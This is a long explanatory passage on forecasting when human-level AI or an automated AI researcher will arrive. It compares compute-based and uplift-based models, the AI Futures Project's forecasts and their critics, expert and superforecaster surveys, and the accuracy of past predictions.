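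A computer as fast as the brain still needs a trained program, so in a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something as capable as a brain. She started from a rough figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain and considered several ways to derive a training requirement from it.

Cotra's lowest estimate assumes that training takes as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, which at 10¹⁵ operations per second gives 10²⁴ operations. The highest assumes that developers would have to repeat evolution. Adding up the activity of all animal nervous systems over a billion years gives about 10⁴¹ operations. For the estimates in between, she imagined a neural network that does roughly as much computing per second as the brain, and used scaling laws to estimate how many training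 examples it would need. The total depends on how long the network has to work on each example before it gets feedback, which could be seconds or years. She gave the childhood estimate a weight of 5%, the evolution estimate 10%, and the neural network estimates most of the rest.

To turn compute requirements into dates, she projected the price of computing, the most anyone would spend on a training run, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute required. The chance of transformative AI by a given year was then the total probability she had assigned to the requirements that somebody could afford to meet by that year. Her median estimate was about 2050.

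Even a range as wide as 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ can still be useful, because effective compute growing 15× a year would cross it in about 14 years. Cotra assumed much slower growth, which is one reason her median was so late. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. The childhood estimate has already failed as a threshold for current methods, since training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations.

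Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE keep a threshold based on the brain but let AI speed up AI research as it takes over more of the work. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median inputs. However, Epoch AI recommends GATE for general lessons about the economics of automation and considers its numerical predictions much less reliable.

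### A threshold from scaling laws

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed a method that doesn't use the brain at all, which it called the Direct Approach. Part of a language model's loss is unavoidable. The remainder, ε, measures how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. It also determines roughly how quickly an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. To reach odds of K to 1, the judge needs about

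ln(K) / ε

tokens of text. If ε is 0.01 and K is 100, that is 460 tokens, or about a page. Halving ε doubles the length. A model whose writing passed as human for the length of a scientific paper could presumably write scientific papers, so a forecaster can use a scaling law to find how much compute would make ε small enough. This is closer to an upper limit than a central estimate, because a model could do useful research while still writing in a recognisable way.

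The result depends heavily on the scaling law. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla scaling law, halving ε takes about 90 times the compute. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured on small transformers, it takes about 1,700 times the compute. Going from one page to 32 pages takes five halvings, so the two compute requirements end up differing by a factor of more than two million. The method also assumes that models improve by imitating text more closely, but much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning.

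### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project takes its threshold from AI's measured performance. Its model is also the most detailed attempt to include AI's effect on its own development, in a loop that works as follows:

1. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve.
2. People and AI systems divide the coding work between them. Tasks that AI can't do yet hold up the rest, and extra coders bring diminishing returns, so four times as many speed up the work about twofold.
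3. Coding work and experimental compute together determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. The number of experiments multiplied by research taste gives research effort.
5. Research effort raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The rule for the last step is

growth of S per year = S^(1 − β) × research effort,

where S is software efficiency and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, constant effort would make S grow exponentially. If β is one, the same effort adds only a fixed amount each year.

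A program runs this loop many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from ranges the forecaster chose, and records when each milestone arrives. The group says that only some of the 33 inputs are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

Coding matters most until the Automated Coder arrives, and research taste matters more afterwards. With Lifland's inputs from December 2025, 38% of simulations reached a point where improvements in taste alone made each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, so further acceleration would need more chips or more help from coding.

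### A version with three inputs

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a much simpler model that gives similar dates for the Automated Coder. It extrapolates coding uplift. An uplift of 1× means no help at all, so the model assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. The time until the Automated Coder is then

doubling time × log₂((uplift at Automated Coder − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

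In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2×, an uplift of 20× for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, this takes about 21 months and gives May 2028.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Automated Coder arrives |
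|---|---|---|
| None | | May 2028 |
| Uplift now | 1.04× | April 2030 |
| Uplift now | 1.2× | May 2029 |
| Uplift now | 4× | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 10 months | March 2030 |
| Uplift at Automated Coder | 10× | December 2027 |
| Uplift at Automated Coder | 32× | September 2028 |
| Uplift at Automated Coder | 100× | May 2029 |

For an error of a given proportion, the doubling time affects the date most. If it is twice as long as Kokotajlo thinks, the date is 21 months later, while halving the amount by which current uplift exceeds 1× adds only five months. But the evidence on current uplift is so poor that it causes at least as much uncertainty. The values of 1.04× from METR's trial and 4× from Anthropic's staff survey give dates 31 months apart. The threshold matters less than either, which is the model's main attraction. Even raising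 it to 100× would delay the date by only a year.

Errors can also add up. A forecaster who believed the staff surveys would use an uplift of 4× and a doubling time of about 3.5 months, and would get a date of May 2027. One who used 1.2× and ten months would get early 2032.

The five-month doubling time is partly a compromise. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the amount by which reported uplift exceeded 1 rose 12-fold in seven months, so it doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey covered an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Even five months is too short if staff now exaggerate much more than they used to. The early trend is also questionable, because METR's 2025 trial found an uplift of 0.84×, and an exponential curve of this kind can't go below 1.

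### Why a threshold in hours is so hard to set

The original version of the full model used METR's time horizon to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. Nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and how much this uncertainty matters depends on how we assume the horizon grows. The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon whose first doubling takes 3.6 months. It compares steady growth, where every doubling takes 3.6 months, with cases where each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before.

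| Threshold | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| A working year | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| 100 working years | 26 months | 44 months | 80 months |

The choice of growth rule hardly affects the wait for a threshold of one month, but for a threshold of 100 years the wait ranges from about two years to almost seven, depending on the rule. We can't easily distinguish the three rules from the data yet, because they differ so little over the first few doublings.

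If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling times add up to a finite total, and the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. The AI Futures Project expects some growth of this kind, reasoning that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doublings can never produce. That is a good argument about the curve's eventual shape, but it doesn't show when the curve starts to bend. METR's historical data fitted steady exponential growth much better than a curve that reaches infinity.

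The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed growth curve. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's version of the model gave 2029 for the Automated Coder with faster-than-exponential growth and 2034 with exponential growth. Using the shorter doubling time of recent years moved the exponential date from 2034 to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the one input that controls the curve's bend could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

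The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks whose results are easy to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and that a ratio well above 100 is plausible. Its author had expected a ratio of four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's, a much smaller gap than Naam's 33-fold estimate. The same AI's horizon could therefore be about 50 times as long on the easily checked tasks as on the internal ones, a difference of nearly six doublings. A threshold in hours means little unless the forecaster says which tasks it refers to, and an AI company's work includes all these kinds.

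### Revenue as an anchor

The third way to set the threshold is to decide how much revenue the leading AI company would have when the Automated Coder arrives. The AI Futures Project finds that revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Tying revenue to capability instead of time lets the forecast account for a chip shortage or faster research.

Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. The group expected this to slow soon, so it estimated current growth at 5–7× a year. At 6× a year, a tenfold error in the revenue threshold would move the date by about 15 months.

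A cruder calculation in the group's December 2025 post extrapolates revenue without linking it to AI ability. The leading companies had about $20 billion of revenue, growing 4.1× a year. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave this calculation some weight but acknowledged that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off.

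### The August 2026 forecasts

Each forecaster ran the full model with all three anchors, gave uplift the most weight, and then adjusted the result by judgement.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

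Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the median that the simple version of the model gives with his inputs. One reason is that uplift in the full model grows faster than exponentially as AI approaches complete automation of coding. His median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The medians span just over two years, but the 90th percentiles span forty years. Much of the long upper tail comes from the forecasters' doubts about the model rather than from its calculations. Halstead's simulations gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland also moved his dates later, to allow for mistakes nobody had found and for shortages of training data. He had made the same kind of adjustment with the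 group's previous model and was glad he had.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident in it. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent, because they all use the same projections of compute and the same feedback loop, and one person chose all the inputs. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder in 2028 can easily find inputs reasonable when they lead to that date.

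The group acknowledges this possible bias and says the forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. Avoiding the results reduces the risk of choosing inputs to get a particular answer, but the methods still aren't independent, because they share a projection of compute growth. If that projection is too high, all three dates are too early.

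### A simpler model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a model with eight inputs after finding the AI Futures Model very complex and too sensitive to the time horizon. He doesn't use the horizon at all. His quantity is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated, and

f = 1 / (1 + (H / E)^v),

where E is effective compute, H is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how readily gains in effective compute turn into automation. People do everything that remains, so their work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the tasks doubles their speed, and automating 99% makes them 100 times as fast.

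Kwa assumed that AI could already do 25–50% of the tasks in January 2026 and that 1/v was between 1.5 and 4.2. With values near the middle of both ranges, going from 37.5% to 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. He assumed that software efficiency grows 5× a year and compute 2.6×, so effective compute grows 13× a year. At that pace, the increase would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The full model also includes AI's help, slower growth in compute after 2029 and ideas that get harder to find, and its median for 99% automation is in 2032.

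The result depends most on v and on how fast ideas get harder to find. With growth constant at 13× a year, varying 1/v alone across Kwa's range would move the date from early 2029 to mid-2034. He doesn't put much weight on the exact date, since he spent only about 15 hours on the project and most of the inputs are educated guesses. He also doubts that anyone could test the model on older data, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

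He claims more broadly that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. That seems too strong. A reasonable person could choose later dates because the growth of compute and how effective compute turns into automation are both uncertain, and a "wall" could include the ordinary slowdown that many forecasters expect around 2030.

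The main models differ in all three parts, and also in the milestone they forecast.

| Model | Quantity | Growth rule | Threshold | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors (2020) | Effective compute | Cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms | Compute needed to train something like a brain | About 2050 |
| Full Takeoff Model | Effective compute | As above, plus help from AI | Brain-based estimate for AGI | 2040 originally |
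| Kokotajlo's three inputs (August 2026) | Coding uplift above 1 | Doubles every five months | 20× uplift | May 2028 |
| Kwa's model (February 2026) | Share of AI research automated | S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute | 99% | 2032 |

### What if some tasks can't be automated?

Kwa's formula for uplift also shows how a few tasks that AI can't automate could make a forecast wrong. If people always had to do 10% of the coding work, uplift could never exceed 10×. Extrapolating to 20× would then give a date for something that never happens, however well the trend had held until then.

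The AI Futures Project thinks it unrealistic that people would stay better than AI at some important coding tasks forever. It therefore models the share of tasks AI can automate as an S-shaped curve that would level off at 105%, so AI reaches 100% at a finite level of ability. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary. In his own model, AI never quite automates everything, but research still becomes hundreds of times more productive by 2035.

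This is a good reply to the worry that the last 1% of the work will take forever, since a company could be transformed well before that work is automated. It doesn't rebut the view that a tenth of the work will stay out of reach for decades, because the human share on Kwa's curve can shrink towards zero. If a tenth did stay out of reach, uplift would level off below 10×, and the available uplift data are too rough to rule that out.

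### The November 2026 update

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

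The simple uplift model shows roughly how far this could move a date. With Kokotajlo's August inputs, uplift should have reached about 2.5× by November. On Cotra's assumptions, METR's estimate implies a staff uplift of about 7×. If those assumptions hold and coding uplift is similar, uplift is two doublings ahead of the model, and the Automated Coder would arrive ten months earlier, in July 2027.

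Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
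| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming progress can accelerate without more chips | 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures simulations that match the 1.7× speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They relied most on METR's assessment, and most of the key evidence behind it isn't public. The other methods add little independent support, since several use reports from Anthropic's staff. An error in how Anthropic measures its progress could affect most of the table.

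The February 2027 result needs particular caution. Discarding simulations that don't match new evidence is a standard way to update a forecast, and it works well if the model is sound and one of its less likely cases has occurred. But evidence that was very unlikely under the model is also a reason to suspect that the model is wrong, and the few surviving simulations may then match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. They also found that the date moved later when they required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2× in May as well.

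In the median surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The evidence for this is mixed. Models did worse than people on Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, but the August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks with checkable answers. If those results hold for research that is harder to check, the early dates are more plausible.

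### Objections to the 2027 forecast

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's help may explain much less of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

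He also finds a sevenfold staff uplift implausible. If extra staff bring the usual diminishing returns, making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many people. Anthropic should then be willing to lose 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3×.

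The OpenAI figure measures the benefit of newer models over GPT-5.2, the alternative in the question, so it leaves out the help that GPT-5.2, itself a capable coding model, already gives. The figure still casts some doubt on the 2027 forecasts, which rely on uplift having grown very quickly in recent months. Perhaps Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI in using AI for research, or people give much higher answers when asked for a multiple than when asked what they would give up.

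Davidson partly answers doubts about what caused the acceleration. If AI's help explains less of it, improvements must have become easier to find for a given amount of research effort, which would also favour faster progress later, unless hiring or the growth of experimental compute also sped up. Tadepalli's point about experimental compute falls under this exception, so the dispute depends partly on spending figures that Anthropic hasn't published. Davidson is less confident of an intelligence explosion than Lifland and colleagues seem to be.

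In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat such an early date as the baseline. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development.

An AI that excels at AI research may also take a long time to match experts in other fields. The AI Futures Model treats this as a further stage of AI research, and the group says its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough. Tadepalli notes that people who expect human-level AI much later often dispute this step. They think progress will depend on collecting data outside AI research, which may require slow work in laboratories, factories and offices. METR's assessment doesn't cover that question, so someone who accepts all of it could expect a Superhuman AI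 Researcher in 2027 but human-level AI many years later.

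## What do experts and forecasters expect?

The AI Futures Project's dates depend partly on its forecasters' intuition, so they are to some extent expert opinion too. Surveys collect opinions directly and from far more people, and most give much later dates than the models do.

### Fifty years of surveys

AI Impacts, a small research project that Katja Grace leads, has collected 20 surveys on the timing of human-level AI, starting with Michie's. Its *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) reports that a little under a third of Michie's 67 respondents expected human-level AI within twenty years, which is more than Muehlhauser's summary suggests. Nearly a third chose fifty years, and the rest expected it to take longer. The median answer was 2022.

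In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was between 2040 and 2050, and for a 90% chance it was 2075. AI Impacts began a series of surveys in 2016, inviting everyone who had published at certain leading AI conferences.

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Years from survey to 50% date |
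|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Not asked | 2022 (a single prediction) | 50 |
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups, 2012–2013 | 170 | 2022 | 2040–2050 | About 30–40 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 |

The median forecast for human-level AI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys is the obvious explanation, although AI Impacts had also started inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two.

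The 2023 survey is the best documented. In her *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace explains that her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 15% replied. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be especially likely to reply. The team also offered payment to attract people with no particular interest in the topic. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the results, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. One exception was people with a first degree from Asia, who were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. They also tended to expect HLMI earlier, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

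AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises them in the subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But by then the answers were almost two years old, and some were obsolete. Todd points out that the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a major open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054, but AI did so in 2026.

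### How the wording changes the date

Grace's team randomly assigned respondents to different versions of its questions, so the 69-year gap between the 2023 medians for HLMI and full automation of labour comes from the wording, not from who answered.

The occupation version asks about particular jobs before asking about all of them. Someone who has just thought about what a surgeon does all day may notice obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. An Anthropic survey found a similar pattern. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. An AI could well have one of these abilities without the other, but people still seem to expect less from AI when they picture work they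 know in detail.

Forecasts also depend on whether the question specifies a year or a probability. In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and their median answer was 40 years away. It asked others for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. If researchers had a settled view of the date, the two questions would have given the same result. AI Impacts combines both sets of answers, so its published medians are a compromise between them.

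How answers are combined can matter just as much. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2030 at 5%, 10% and 60%. The average is 25% and the median is 10%. Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers about tasks with those about occupations and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The HLMI question alone had given roughly a 50% chance by 2048.

The economist Robin Hanson instead asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and most said 10% or less. If 10% took 20 years, the remaining 90% would take another 180 at a constant pace, or about 38 if the pace doubled every decade. Only one of the six experts who commented on acceleration had seen any, but the sample is tiny. AI Impacts asked researchers similar questions in 2016 and, at a first look, didn't find that the answers implied such late dates.

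### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. LEAP surveys the same people every month, so changes of mind are easier to see than in most surveys, which question a new sample each time. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions.

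LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) received answers from 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and 157 were economists and research staff at policy think tanks. The panel's median is therefore not the median view of people who build AI.

The experts' median of 2050 for AGI comes from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the figures are roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Like the experts, the superforecasters gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, but their median date was 2047.

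Since 2022, superforecasters seem to have roughly doubled their estimate of the chance of AGI by mid-century, while hardly changing their estimate for 2100. In the institute's earlier tournament, they put the chance at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The new figures imply about a 40% chance by 2047, though the questions and participants differ.

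The panel also expects AI to matter more than it predicted in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

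In spring 2026 the experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, well above the roughly 20% chance they gave to AGI by 2039. The first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the difference suggests that many panellists think AI could change the world as much as agriculture did even before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI. The panel's 2050 date is therefore not a forecast of when AI will become that important.

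LEAP's questions have caused confusion too. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on a forum, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. A commenter objected that this misreported the answers, and the institute issued a correction. The question had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened. A forecaster who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

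More recent surveys cover consequences as well as dates. In Wave 10, the panel forecast what would follow if AI progress by 2030 were slow or rapid. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow.

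### Metaculus

On Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 its main AGI question had nearly 2,000 responses, which together gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The median forecast was once 50 years away.

The question has unusually specific terms. A single AI system has to meet all four of these conditions:

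- It passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8-scale model of a Ferrari racing car.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

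The Metaculus definition is stricter than LEAP's because it includes physical work, which LEAP leaves out. An AI that outperformed every lawyer and programmer would still fail the Metaculus test if it couldn't build the model car. But the definition is also looser, because it never requires a system to do anyone's job. Models have improved fastest on tests like MMLU and programming exercises, so the date may depend mainly on when a robot can build the car and on how determined the judges are.

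### Why are the dates so far apart?

| Who | When asked | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | Four tests, one of them physical | 2033 |
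| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date covers only AI research, while LEAP doesn't count AGI as having arrived until most of its panel agrees that it exists. Agreement could take some time, given the disagreement over Claude Opus 4.5.

The age of a survey matters too. Researchers answered the 2023 survey before reasoning models existed, and LEAP's panel answered Wave 8 six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Opinion among people who follow AI closely has shifted since then. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. But journalists pick out people who have changed their minds, so news reports can't show how much the typical researcher's view has changed.

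Old data can't explain most of the gap between LEAP and the modellers, though. When Wave 8 ran, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was already mid-2028, and both groups could see the same public evidence. The panel's view of AI's importance had risen by only 0.2 points over nine months in which the longest time horizon on METR's chart grew several-fold. Since the panellists responded so mildly to that evidence, one more report would probably not move their AGI date by twenty years.

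Forecasts depend heavily on who is asked. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who volunteered to forecast AI progress in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, 17 years earlier than the researchers' date for HLMI. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach because it leaves out physical tasks, but people who seek out such a survey probably also take early dates more seriously than most.

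AI research can attract optimists in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are hopeful about their field's potential. AI Impacts adds that people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Both biases should be strongest among people trying to build human-level AI. In the Anthropic survey, 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, more than twice the share among US adults. But the staff also use the newest models all day and may see unreleased ones, so they could be both biased and better informed.

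People who build detailed models of when human-level AI will arrive are also likely to have expected early dates before they started, since someone who expects it in 2070 has little reason to spend years modelling it. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people chosen at random, though this doesn't make them wrong.

Finally, the groups put very different amounts of effort into their answers. The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes and covers dozens of topics, so respondents spend a minute or two on the date of HLMI. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, says his own forecasts for the panel are rushed.

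LEAP's answers about METR's time horizon show how forecasts can conflict when people don't work through the arithmetic. When Wave 8 opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the same as METR's long-run trend. Yet the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030. At that pace, getting from 3.4 to eight hours takes one and a quarter doublings, or about nine months, which would put it in autumn 2027. For eight hours to arrive only in 2030, growth would have to slow to about a quarter of that pace at the start of 2027.

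Some experts may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown, and the long-term question could be read as requiring something harder than METR's usual measure. The medians may also come from different people. But it seems more likely that many panellists answered the near-term question by extending the trend and the long-term one by intuition. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 was much closer to the trend. If experts lean towards late dates whenever a question concerns the 2030s and beyond, their AGI date may also be too late.

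Forecasters who build a model have to make such answers consistent, and someone who has spent weeks on one definition is unlikely to give 2047 and 2116 for nearly the same event. Their forecasts can still be wrong by decades if the model includes a wrong assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### Does knowing about AI help in forecasting it?

Researchers know which methods are promising and what current models can't do, which should help them predict the next year or two. A forecast of human-level AI also depends on how much money investors will provide, how quickly companies can build power plants and whether AI will speed up its own development. Few researchers study any of these. Only 10.3% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

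Forecasting is also a skill that people learn from feedback, and nobody can get feedback on a forecast for 2047 until that year. AI Impacts compares asking when human-level AI will arrive to asking a dam designer how long a dam will take to build, and suggests that the future of AI is unusually far from anyone's expertise. The framing effects are the best evidence for this, because forecasts that shift by 69 years depending on whether the question mentions tasks or jobs are not much use.

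Superforecasters get feedback on their forecasts that researchers lack, but they built their track records mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or so. On such questions, assuming that little will change usually works well. That habit could mislead them about a technology that improves tenfold in a year, and Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress by more than the AI experts did. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* also notes that nobody had tested superforecasters on forecasts this far ahead.

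LEAP's experts and superforecasters have very different skills but arrived at similar dates, 2050 and 2047. Their agreement would be good evidence for a date around mid-century if both kinds of skill were useful here and the groups had reasoned independently. But they could just as easily share an assumption, such as that large economic changes always take decades. The level of expertise may also be a poor guide. In a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the median was 2061 among 200 AI experts and 2039 among 548 non-experts, whereas in LEAP the public expects slower progress than the experts.

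Grace calls the researchers' dates rough estimates, but argues that they are still worth having because governments act on guesses about AI whether or not anyone writes the guesses down. The spread of opinion is probably more informative than the median. In 2023, before reasoning models and before anyone had reported AI doubling the pace of research, the combined answers of AI researchers already gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

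## How accurate have past forecasts been?

People have been predicting human-level AI since 1950, and some of their dates have passed. Forecasters have also made many short-range predictions about test scores, revenue and other indicators, which we can compare with what happened. The researchers who expected HLMI in 2047 won't learn for years whether they were right.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

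In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions made since 1950, reducing each to a single year and using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. They tested two popular theories about experts. One is that experts always place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. The other is that experts place it just before their own deaths, in time for it to save them.

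Armstrong and Sotala found weak support for the first theory and none for the second. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) from laypeople. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, and the two concluded that expertise had added nothing.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with laypeople came from a misread spreadsheet, and both agreed. Their data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or an argument, so Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good appear in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

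| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
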